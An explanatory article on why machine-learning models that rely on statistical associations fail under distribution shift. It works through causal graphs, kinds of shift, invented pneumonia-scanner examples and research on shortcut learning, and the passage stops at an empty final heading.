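# Why predictive models built on associations fail when conditions change or inputs are manipulated

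## Prediction, association and cause

A predictive model is a rule for guessing something unknown from known information. A bank might use a loan application to predict whether the borrower will default, and a radiology department might use a chest X-ray to predict whether the patient has pneumonia. The known information makes up the *features*, X, and the unknown is the *target*, Y. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past examples in which both X and Y were recorded.

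A predictive model can do very well on new cases from the same source as its training examples, then do badly in another hospital, in a later year, or against a person who has worked out which features matter. A common explanation is that the model learned associations when it needed to learn causes. An *association* is any statistical dependence between a feature and the target, whatever produces it. Researchers disagree about how much of these failures this explains and whether causal knowledge would prevent them. Understanding their disagreement requires some terms from statistics and the theory of causation.

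### What a model estimates and what training minimises

For a case with features x, the model estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of each value of the target Y among cases with those features. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses this formula to describe disease classification, outcome prediction and the tracing of organs on a scan. The formula does not specify how X and Y came to be related.

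That omission is old and, for many purposes, harmless. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins its history of the field with the astronomer Edmond Halley, who in 1693 used the birth and death records of Breslau to make a table of how many people of each age were living there. From the table he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so what a life annuity should cost. As Hardt and Recht put it, prediction "requires no physics", and Halley could make these estimates without a theory of why people die.

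Training needs a measure of error, and the simplest charges 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. What one would like to make small is the *risk*, the average charge over all the cases that the source could ever produce. Nobody can compute it without knowing the joint distribution of X and Y, so the computer minimises the average over the m examples on record instead:

R_emp(f) = (1/m) · Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

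where f is the rule. This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary form of training. With a yes-or-no target, the rule with the lowest possible risk guesses whichever answer has the higher probability given x.

Why should a low average on past cases carry over to new ones? Statistical learning theory answers with bounds such as the one that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule f in the class under consideration satisfies

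R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √{ [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m }.

Here h, the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of the class. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. Linear rules on nine features have h = 10. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.095, so the error rate on new cases exceeds the rate on recorded ones by at most 9.5 percentage points. More data lower this limit. The bound requires all the cases, old and new, to be independent draws from the same distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" when a problem violates that condition.

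### What a held-out test can show

In practice, people test a model by shuffling the records, keeping a portion out of training and scoring the finished model on that portion. The score estimates accuracy on new cases from the same *domain*, a setting (such as a hospital, a year or a population) whose data follow one joint distribution of features and target. It cannot show whether an association will last, because an association that holds throughout the domain also holds in the held-out portion. A model that exploits the association gains about as much there as it did in training, whether the association reflects a quirk of one hospital's paperwork or a fact about lungs.

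Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling data is partly responsible for these failures. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The people who turned it into MNIST, a popular benchmark, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This removed the evidence of which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

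*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that predictors with the same held-out performance often behave very differently in real-world use. Detecting the difference requires data from another source. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) therefore scored their pneumonia detectors separately on unseen scans from the hospitals that had supplied the training data (the internal score) and on scans from a different hospital system (the external score).

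### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A joint distribution describes how things stand. It does not describe what would happen if somebody altered them, and for that one needs a *causal graph*, which shows each variable as a point and each direct cause as an arrow: sun exposure → skin damage → skin cancer. In the standard theory the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the process that sets its value given its direct causes, written P(variable | its causes). The product of the mechanisms is the joint distribution:

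P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ).

Probability theory allows many other ways to factor a joint distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen single this one out because its factors can represent physical processes, so it makes sense to imagine one changing while the others stay the same.

A change of that sort, made from outside to one mechanism, is an *intervention*. The strictest kind, do(X = x), replaces X's mechanism with the constant x, which removes the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In a three-variable example in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026), do(B = 7) replaces B's mechanism with the number 7 and leaves the other two alone. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, also describe soft interventions, which replace a mechanism with a different mechanism rather than a constant. A hospital that rewrites its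 rules on who gets a bedside scan has made a soft intervention.

Observing that X equals x is different from setting X to x, and P(Y | X = x) can differ greatly from P(Y | do(X = x)). Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with toy data on two genes that have the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. Gene A directly causes the trait, while gene B has no effect on it but is correlated with it because a third factor influences both gene B and the trait. The two genes are equally useful for predicting the trait from measurements alone. But knocking out gene A, which sets its activity to zero, weakens the trait, while knocking out gene B leaves the trait unchanged.

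The arithmetic locates the difference. Suppose that X and Y have a single common cause, Z. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), whereas

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(y | x, z).

The two sums differ only in their weights on Z. Observing x gives evidence about Z, so the values of Z are weighted by P(z | x). When an experimenter sets x, it gives no evidence about Z, so the weights remain P(z). For gene B, x also makes no difference to Y once z is given, so the lower sum reduces to P(y) and the knock-out has no effect on Y.

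### Where associations come from

A lasting association between a feature and the target can arise in four ways.

- The feature causes the target. Hours in the sun predict skin damage because sunlight damages skin.
- The target causes the feature. A cough helps to predict lung cancer because the cancer produces the cough, an example from *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*.
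- A common cause produces both. Vitamin D levels predict skin damage because sunlight affects the two of them. Castro and colleagues add that, on this picture, vitamin supplements would do nothing to the damaged cells.
- Both affect who gets into the sample. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* supposes that ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population at large. Either one sends people to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Among the clinic's patients, then, a person without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection.

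A feature that directly causes the target is a *causal feature*, and one that is an effect of the target is an *anti-causal feature*. Chance can also produce an association in a finite sample, though more data will usually remove it.

Data on X and Y alone cannot show whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden common cause affects both. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that any joint distribution of two variables that could come from the first structure could also come from the other two, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how the data arose. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the picture beforehand. Editing a picture of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so the lesion's appearance is an anti-causal feature for predicting melanoma. The edit would change the label if the label were a doctor's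 judgment of "suspicious" made by looking at the same picture.

The distinction between association and cause does not matter for prediction within a single domain. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, point out that associations due to common causes or reverse causation can improve prediction, and that even an association due to selection can help as long as the new cases go through the same selection. They imagine a model developed in London to predict whether a COVID-19 test will be positive. It should perform well in the North East of England if the same factors determine who gets tested there. It will underperform if it is used to predict infection in the whole population, most of whom were never tested.

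### Two hospitals: an invented example

The numbers that follow are made up. In hospital 1, half of the patients who have a chest X-ray have pneumonia (Y = yes). The model has two features. The first, A, is lung opacity, a cloudy patch on the image. Three quarters of the patients with pneumonia have one, and so do a quarter of the patients without, so A agrees with Y 75% of the time. The second, S, is a mark that a portable scanner leaves on the image. Staff use it to scan the sicker patients in bed, so S agrees with Y 90% of the time. A and S are independent given Y.

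The scanner example is based on a real case. Most of the scans that Zech and colleagues obtained from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were portable scans of inpatients. Doctors order portable scans for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Among patients with portable scans, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The link in the invented hospital is much stronger, to keep the arithmetic simple.

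Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 1. An opacity is three times as common with pneumonia as without it (75% against 25%), so finding one multiplies the odds by 3 and finding none divides them by 3. For the mark, the factor is 9 (90% against 10%). The two factors multiply because the opacity and the mark are independent given Y.

| Opacity (A) | Portable mark (S) | Share of patients | Odds on pneumonia | Probability of pneumonia | Best guess |
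|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 35% | 27 to 1 | 96% | pneumonia |
| no | yes | 15% | 3 to 1 | 75% | pneumonia |
| yes | no | 15% | 1 to 3 | 25% | no pneumonia |
| no | no | 35% | 1 to 27 | 4% | no pneumonia |

The best guess matches the mark in every row. Opacity changes the probability, so a model that outputs probabilities would use it, but it never moves the probability across one half. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for hospital 1 therefore uses only the mark and ignores the lungs. This rule is 90% accurate, compared with 75% for a rule that uses opacity alone, and a large held-out test at hospital 1 would confirm both figures.

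P(Y = yes | S = yes) is 0.9, but P(Y = yes | do(S = yes)) is 0.5, because half of the patients would still have pneumonia if staff used the portable scanner on everybody. Retouching X-rays to show opacity would not change that share either. Both features are anti-causal, so the direction of the arrow cannot explain why one is safer than the other. Opacity is safer because the mechanism behind it is less likely to change. P(A | Y) reflects what an infection does to lung tissue, and in the example it is the same in hospital 2. P(S | Y) reflects a ward routine, which is different in hospital 2. If the mark agrees with Y for a share q of patients there, the rule from hospital 1 has accuracy q. This is worse than opacity alone if q is below 0.75, and worse than a coin toss if q is below 0.5.

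An *unstable cue* is a feature, like S, whose association with the target changes across the domains under consideration. Many papers use the term "spurious" instead. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

### The argument in general form

1. Training rewards every association that holds in the training data, whatever produces it.
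2. Some of those associations depend on circumstances, such as a ward routine or the way people came into the sample.
3. Circumstances change (a *distribution shift*), or someone changes them on purpose.
4. So the model's error rises.

Premise 1 is close to a restatement of ERM. To reach the conclusion, we must also assume that the model relies on the associations that change and that they change for the worse. If hospital 2 kept its portable scanners more strictly for pneumonia patients, q might be 0.95, and the rule would do better there than at the training hospital. Zech and colleagues found that their detectors mostly lost accuracy at other hospitals, but they also say that external performance can be better or worse than internal performance.

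## What can change between one setting and another

A rule's accuracy in a new hospital depends on what differs there. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) in training and in use. That definition covers changes as different as a new scanner and a new disease, so researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes.

### Kinds of shift

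The joint distribution of features and target splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

Three of the usual names refer to these factors, and a fourth refers to how cases get into the data.

- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones, but patients with the same features run the same risk as before.
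- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. A disease is rarer in the new hospital but looks the same in the people who have it. Medical papers often call this prevalence shift.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y | X) changes, so the same features call for a different prediction. Two clinics might grade identical scans on different scales.
- *Change of selection*: the training data come through a filter that the new cases do not pass through, or pass through differently.

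Selection can make the training cases differ from new cases even when both come from the same population. If R = 1 marks a case that enters the training data, the model learns from P(X, Y | R = 1). Castro and colleagues distinguish three cases. If entry depends on the features alone, P(Y | X) stays the same and the result resembles a covariate shift. If entry depends on the target alone, the result is a label shift. If it depends on both, P(Y | X) can change.

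Selection can also bias a model through a variable that is not among its inputs. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, imagine a model that estimates a tumour's volume from a CT scan. The reading rises with the size of the tumour and with the dose of contrast agent, which makes tissue more visible. Discarding poor images is selection on X and leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, but P(Y | X) changes if patients on a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset. The contrast agent then accounts for more of a given reading in the training data than in the population, so the same reading corresponds to a smaller tumour, and the model will tend to underestimate tumours elsewhere.

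The categories overlap. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that a label shift can also change P(Y | X), so many label shifts are concept shifts too under the definition above. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, define concept shift more narrowly, requiring P(X) to stay constant. They add a case in which P(X | Y) changes but P(Y) does not, such as when two hospitals' machines produce different images of the same disease. They say that several parts of the distribution usually change together in healthcare.

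### Shift, overfitting and noise

A model can also make errors without any shift. It *overfits* when it matches peculiarities of its training examples. It is then less accurate on held-out cases from the same domain than on the training examples, and more examples from that domain usually narrow the gap. Noise is error that no rule using the available features can remove, such as the mark rule's 10% error in hospital 1.

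A model that suffers from shift may perform well on held-out data and fail only elsewhere. Dockès and colleagues stress that more data from the same sources will not correct the bias. Simplifying the model will not correct it by itself either. They trained models on 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict whether people smoked, and tested them on 9,000 participants whose ages could differ from those in training. A flexible model outperformed a linear one with or without the age shift. Simplicity can even hurt under pure covariate shift, because a straight line that fits young people well may fit older people poorly, even though a single curve describes both groups.

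A fall in accuracy might also mean that the new domain is harder to predict. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) separates the two explanations by comparing the old model with the best model for the new domain that uses the same information. The gap between them is the loss in accuracy due to the shift.

### The scanner mark in hospital 2

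In the invented example, suppose that half of hospital 2's patients have pneumonia, as in hospital 1, and that opacity has the same relationship to the disease in both hospitals. The hospitals then differ only in how often the portable scanner's mark agrees with the disease.

| Agreement of mark with pneumonia | Accuracy of mark rule | Accuracy of opacity rule | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
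| 95% | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% (as in hospital 1) | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

The mark remains the better cue when agreement is above 75%, so a hospital with a slightly different routine and, say, 80% agreement would lose accuracy by switching to the opacity rule. At 10% agreement, a rule that guessed the opposite of the mark would be right 90% of the time, so the new hospital is as predictable as the old one, and the old rule fails there only because of the shift.

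A patient with the mark but no opacity has a 75% probability of pneumonia in hospital 1, 25% where agreement is 50%, and about 4% where it is 10%. The mix of features also changes, with the share of patients who have both signs falling from 35% to 25% and then to 15%. Only the ward routine, P(S | Y), has changed, but this alters both P(X) and P(Y | X), so a statistician who looked only at those two factors would report a complicated shift.

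### Shifts as changed mechanisms

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, define a mechanism shift as any change in P(variable | its causes). The kinds of shift above are then changes at different places in a causal graph. When the features cause the target, a covariate shift is a change in the mechanism that produces the features, and a concept shift is a change in the mechanism that produces the target from them. When the target causes the features, a label shift is a change in the mechanism that produces the target. A change of selection is a change in the mechanism that sets R, whose causes may be the features, the target or both.

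*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason to expect one mechanism to change without the others. It assumes that the process turning a cause into an effect contains no information about how common each value of the cause is. If those frequencies change, there is no reason to expect the process to change with them. The reverse conditional, P(cause | effect), depends on both the process and the frequencies, so it can change when either does. The paper presents the independence assumption as a plausible claim about nature but does not prove it, and its simple setting also excludes hidden common causes. Two mechanisms can still change at once, as when a hospital buys new scanners in the same month as it opens a maternity ward.

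A causal description of the change helps in choosing a remedy. Butler and colleagues imagine a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and loses accuracy at a second hospital. The inputs are distributed differently there, so the staff give more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The staff needed to calibrate the instruments. A change in P(Y | X) can come from a changed mechanism, from a hidden common cause that has become more or less frequent, or from selection, and comparing P(Y | X) in the two settings is not enough to tell which. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) similarly warns that a remedy for scanner differences will fail when the prevalence of disease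 has changed.

A graph also lets us make predictions about shifts that have not happened yet. Subbaswamy and colleagues mark every arrow that might change as unstable. They prove that P(Y | chosen features) is the same in every domain if the mechanism behind Y is stable and no unstable arrow lies on a path that carries statistical dependence between those features and Y. In their pneumonia graph, the hospital department influences both the style of an X-ray and the chance that the patient has pneumonia, and the arrow from department to style is unstable. A model given only the X-ray and its style will learn the dependence that runs through the department. Adding the department as a feature blocks that path and makes the prediction stable.

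All of this requires a correct causal graph. Butler and colleagues concede that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, but they think even rough knowledge of what causes what is useful.

### Why the direction of the arrow matters

Now let hospital 2 keep everything from hospital 1 except the number of sick patients. Opacity still has a *sensitivity* of 75% (the share of patients with pneumonia who show it) and a *specificity* of 75% (the share without pneumonia who do not). Write π for the prevalence of pneumonia. Bayes' rule gives

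P(pneumonia | opacity) = 0.75π / [0.75π + 0.25(1 − π)].

Suppose an opacity appears in 75% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of patients without it. If the prevalence of pneumonia is 50%, a patient with an opacity has a 75% probability of having pneumonia. If the prevalence is 10%, then among 1,000 patients, 75 of the 100 with pneumonia show an opacity, and so do 225 of the 900 without it. The probability of pneumonia given an opacity is then 75 out of 300, or 25%. At the lower prevalence, a patient with an opacity probably doesn't have pneumonia, even though lungs react to infection in the same way.

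The opacity rule is still right for 75% of patients only because its sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. If its sensitivity were 90% and its specificity 60%, its accuracy would fall from 75% to 63%. Accuracy can therefore depend on prevalence, and *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) finds that it is among the most frequently used measures in medical image analysis. At 10% prevalence, a rule that declared everybody free of pneumonia would be 90% accurate, so a rule can stop being useful even if its accuracy doesn't change.

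When the features cause the target, a change in the mix of features does not by itself change the correct prediction for a given set of features. If people in one town spend more hours in the sun than people in another, more of them will have skin damage, but the risk at a given number of hours can be the same in both towns. The correct prediction stays the same as long as the mechanism is stable and the features include the relevant causes. When the target causes the features, a stable mechanism is not enough, because the correct prediction also depends on how common the target is.

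### Age and the electrocardiogram

Blaas and colleagues studied the anti-causal case with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Heart disease (Y) alters the recording (X). Age (V) affects both the recording and the risk of disease, so the joint distribution is P(V) · P(Y | V) · P(X | Y, V).

If only the age distribution P(V) changes, the probability of disease given a patient's recording and age stays the same, because it is proportional to P(Y | V) · P(X | Y, V), which does not contain P(V). A model that uses both the recording and the age is therefore stable. A model that uses the recording alone is generally not, because it has to average over the ages that a patient with that recording might have, and that average depends on P(V).

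How much leaving out V worsens predictions varies. In one simulation, a high reading indicated disease in one group and its absence in the other, and 40% of the training cases came from the second group. The predictor without V did worse than random guessing when the second group made up more than 80% of the new cases. In another simulation, the disease affected the signal so strongly that leaving out V made almost no difference. Whether to include V also depends on the causal graph. If V does not cause the disease and the two are associated only through a common cause, a change in that association can make the predictor with V less robust than the one without.

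For a test on real recordings, Blaas and colleagues used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. They trained models to detect four groups of abnormality, then drew test sets in which the share of patients over 74 rose from 25% to 90%. Performance fell on almost every measure. Adding age as an input helped slightly but inconsistently for some diagnoses, and did no harm. A model predicting age from the ECG could explain only 64% of the variation in age, so the recordings did not fully determine it.

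The theory correctly predicted that age was safe to include, but the benefit was small. The experiment also favoured the theory, because the researchers produced the shift by resampling on age, which by design does not change the other two factors. Because there were too few older patients to train a comparison model on the shifted population, the results do not show how much of the fall came from the shift and how much from older patients' ECGs being harder to read.

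### Cases that strain the definitions

In *Do predictive models need to be causal?*, the statistician Thomas Lumley discusses a benchmark dataset of North American mushrooms from two genera, *Lepiota* and *Agaricus*. A standard algorithm predicts very well which ones are edible from gill colour and other visible traits. The same model would misclassify some death caps, which belong to a third genus, *Amanita*, as edible.

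Both P(X) and P(Y | X) have changed. The new genus has a different mix of traits, and traits that went with edible species now go with a deadly one. Gill colour does not cause edibility. Lumley suggests that the two go together because an ancestor that gained or lost a toxin happened to look a certain way, and its descendants inherited both the looks and the chemistry. Lineage would then be a common cause, and the new domain contains a lineage that the training data did not. Adding genus to the features would not fix the model, because it has no example of *Amanita* to learn from. The causal account gives a reason to distrust the model's prediction but does not provide a better one.

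**A change of policy.** *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change of loan policy as a common example of concept shift. A rise in interest rates fits this description, because it makes the same borrower more likely to default and so changes the mechanism behind Y. But if the bank starts lending to people it used to refuse, the change is in selection. P(Y | X) then stays the same if the old refusals depended only on the recorded features, but may change if loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions.

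Policies can also alter a feature. In an example from Butler and colleagues, one clinic prescribes the drug donepezil only for advanced dementia symptoms, so a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is close. A model trained there would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. A policy can even change what the target means, as when doctors redefined sepsis around organ dysfunction instead of inflammation. The kind of shift a policy change causes therefore depends on which mechanism the policy controls.

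**A category never seen in training.** Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no code of its own in the standard classification of diseases until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases under labels such as pneumonia. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists the appearance of a new disease in a pandemic under covariate shift. This is doubtful because covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, and the correct label for some patients is now one that did not exist when the model was trained.

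P(Y | X = x) is a ratio with P(X = x) as its denominator, at least when the features are discrete. If x never occurs in the training domain, the ratio is zero over zero. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) concludes that a change in P(Y | X) is not well defined in such regions, so it is neither true nor false that the conditional "stayed the same". This problem affects the example of covariate shift in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), where a classifier trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. Label shift has the corresponding problem, since P(X | Y = COVID-19) is undefined in data where nobody has COVID-19.

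A causal mechanism is defined even for values of its causes that have not yet occurred. The virus would have affected lungs in a certain way in 2018 if anyone had caught it. But training data from 2018 contain no examples of that effect, and reweighting the data cannot create any. Dockès and colleagues make the same point about a heart-failure dataset that includes only men.

### What random sampling guarantees

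A model can avoid these difficulties if it is used only on the collection from which its data were randomly sampled. Lumley considers a tax office that audits a random sample of its documents and uses the results to find fraud in the rest. Because the sample is random, R is independent of X and Y, and P(X, Y | R = 1) equals P(X, Y) for the whole collection. An association in the sample will therefore hold in the collection, apart from sampling error, and the office can use it without knowing why it exists.

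The guarantee covers only documents that could have entered the sample, which excludes next year's, so Lumley limits the claim to the short term. A held-out test has the same limit. Even a second dataset from an independent team is not a random sample of future patients. Dockès and colleagues observe that if people with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, every study may miss them.

Outside the sampled population, we need some other reason to expect an association to hold, and for Lumley "causality is all we've got". The feature need not cause the target, because a shared cause can also link them. Hangovers this weekend predict drinking next weekend because both reflect the person's drinking habits, even though a hangover probably makes people drink less, if it has any effect. The scanner mark in hospital 1 also predicted pneumonia for a causal reason, but that reason was a ward routine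 that hospital 2 did not share. An explanation for an association supports using it elsewhere only if the same mechanisms operate there.

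## Why training settles on unstable cues

In hospital 1, ordinary training would produce a model that relies on the portable scanner's mark, because no rule based on opacity is as accurate. But models also rely on unstable cues when a stable feature would have classified every training example correctly. This is harder to explain, and researchers do not agree on what to call it.

### What "spurious" and "shortcut" mean

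In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a third variable rather than from causation. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%). Of the 287 papers, 44% called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because using it does harm, and 18% because a person would not use it. A paper could fall into more than one category.

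These definitions can classify the same correlation differently. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tidal range and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense. It is also stable, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. They add that no correlation holds under every possible distribution, so requiring one to generalise means little until someone specifies the new data.

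Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of unstable cues. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) groups examples by class and by an attribute that occurs in more than one class, such as the background of a photograph. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that a group-based definition misses perfect correlations, where the training data contain no counterexamples. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified definition.

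For prediction, it helps to separate three kinds of association that the word "spurious" runs together.

| Association | Example | With more data from the same source | In a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence in a finite sample | One of 1,000 irrelevant blood measurements happens to track a disease | Fades | Absent |
| Real and stable, but with no direct causal link | Tidal range and brightness of the night | Remains | Remains |
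| Real but dependent on local circumstances | Scanner mark and pneumonia | Remains | May change |

*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows by simulation that chance correlations become stronger as the number of features grows. If 1,000 independent measurements have nothing to do with a disease, the strongest sample correlation between any of them and the disease will typically be about 0.33 with 100 patients and about 0.03 with 10,000.

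A *shortcut* is an unstable cue that a trained model relies on. The definition applies regardless of the direction of causation, so even a direct cause of the target can be a shortcut if it affects the target in the training hospitals but not elsewhere.

### Why the training data cannot identify shortcuts

In *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) imagine a model that predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays pooled from four hospitals. The X-rays show lung opacity, which the infection causes, and the number of ribs, which the infection does not affect. Each X-ray also has its hospital's watermark in the corner. Some hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, so the watermark helps predict the disease. A fifth hospital then adopts the model, but its X-rays have no watermark.

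The three features differ in the paths that connect them to the disease in a causal graph. Opacity has the same paths carrying dependence between it and the disease in all five hospitals. The watermark is missing at least one such path in the fifth hospital, and the rib count has none in any hospital. Bellamy and colleagues call a feature like the watermark a "shortcut feature" whether or not a model uses it. Given enough data, training will discard the rib count but keep opacity and the watermark, because both predict the disease. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that only causal knowledge can distinguish opacity from the watermark, and that developers should remove the watermark before training, for instance by cropping the images.

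The core of this argument is hard to dispute, because the training data are the same whether the fifth hospital stamps its scans like one of the other four or leaves them unstamped. No calculation on those data alone can show which features will keep their meaning there.

Developers can detect some unstable cues without causal knowledge by comparing data from different sources. All the scans from one hospital have the same watermark, so the watermark predicts nothing within that hospital. A developer who knows where each scan came from can see that the association exists only between hospitals, and some training methods use such comparisons. However, finding an association within each of four hospitals would not prove that it holds in a fifth. Experts also cannot name every unstable cue. For example, scanners from different manufacturers encode images slightly differently, which leaves a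 signature that people cannot see and therefore cannot crop out.

### When a stable feature would be enough

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study why models learn shortcuts in deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, a stable feature predicts the label perfectly and a straight boundary separates the classes, while the unstable cue predicts the label correctly in only a fraction p of the training examples. Their running example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels, trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

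In the simplest version, the classifier computes

score = w · shape + v · background

and guesses "cow" if the score is positive. Shape is positive for cows and negative for camels, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, adjusts the weights w and v in small steps that reduce the error. If it runs long enough, it approaches the *max-margin* rule. Among the rules that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero, this is the one with the smallest weights, measured by √(w² + v²).

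If every cow has shape +1 and every camel −1, the max-margin rule gives shape a weight of w = 1 and background a weight of v = 0, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass. The rule uses the background as a shortcut only if something is added to this setup, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two additions that have this effect.

### Geometric skew

Real photographs vary in difficulty. Suppose the cows on grass include some hard cases with shape 0.5, while the few cows on sand are all easy cases with shape 2. The camels mirror the cows. Shape alone still classifies everything correctly, but the hard cases need w = 2 to reach a score of 1.

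The rule w = 0.8, v = 0.6 meets the same requirement with weights of size 1, half as large. A hard cow on grass scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1, and an easy cow on sand scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1. This is the max-margin rule, so training approaches it. A hard cow on sand scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel.

The background helps separate the large group, so the weight on shape only has to be large enough to separate the small one. The model can therefore use smaller weights when the small group is easier to separate than the whole dataset, a difference that Nagarajan and colleagues call *geometric skew*. They found the pattern that this requires in two standard image collections, where the weights needed to separate the classes by stable features grew with the number of examples. They do not explain the growth, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder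 examples.

Let r be the size of the weights needed for the small group alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples, using only the stable features. They prove that the cue's weight satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the bounds are 0 and 3, which are too far apart to be informative. They are more useful when r is near 0 or 1. As counterexamples become scarce, r approaches 0 and v rises to about 1 or more, so reversing the cue lowers a score by about 2 or more, enough to turn a score of 1 negative. When r is close to 1, v cannot be far above zero.

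In one experiment, a classifier learned to separate the first five handwritten digits from the other five, with an added colour cue that matched the label to varying degrees. The more closely colour matched the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was when the colours were reversed at test time. In a similar test with coloured lines on photographs, a deep image network lost roughly 10% or more of its accuracy. In a third experiment, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by about 20% or more when all the test pictures were green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between colour channels, which people would not notice by looking at the pictures.

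### Statistical skew

In the earlier case where shape is always +1 or −1, the max-margin rule ignores the background. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs and gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. Every example pushes the shape weight w up, while 90% push the background weight v up and 10% push it down, so the first step moves v by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much as w.

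Later steps undo this very slowly. Under the exponential loss, the loss on each example is e^(−s), where s is its score in favor of the correct label. The background weight v settles near ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.1, where the few large errors on mismatched backgrounds balance the many small errors on matched ones. The shape weight w keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, because the errors that drive it keep shrinking. Once v has fallen to 10% of w, reaching 5% takes about 59,000 times as long as training has taken so far. In practice people stop well before that. A classifier stopped at v/w = 0.5 would label ordinary cows on sand correctly, but would mislabel them if the sand registered more than twice as strongly as in the training pictures.

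Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers, in which the cue's relative influence shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly for larger p. They call the imbalance *statistical skew*. To isolate it in neural networks, they made two copies of each image in a set, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new points, so it cannot create geometric skew. Even so, the networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, in both a digit task and a photograph task.

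In these easy tasks, the cue has no lasting influence on linear classifiers when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues do not extend this claim to deep networks on real problems, where they expect many other kinds of failure.

### Easy features and tied rules

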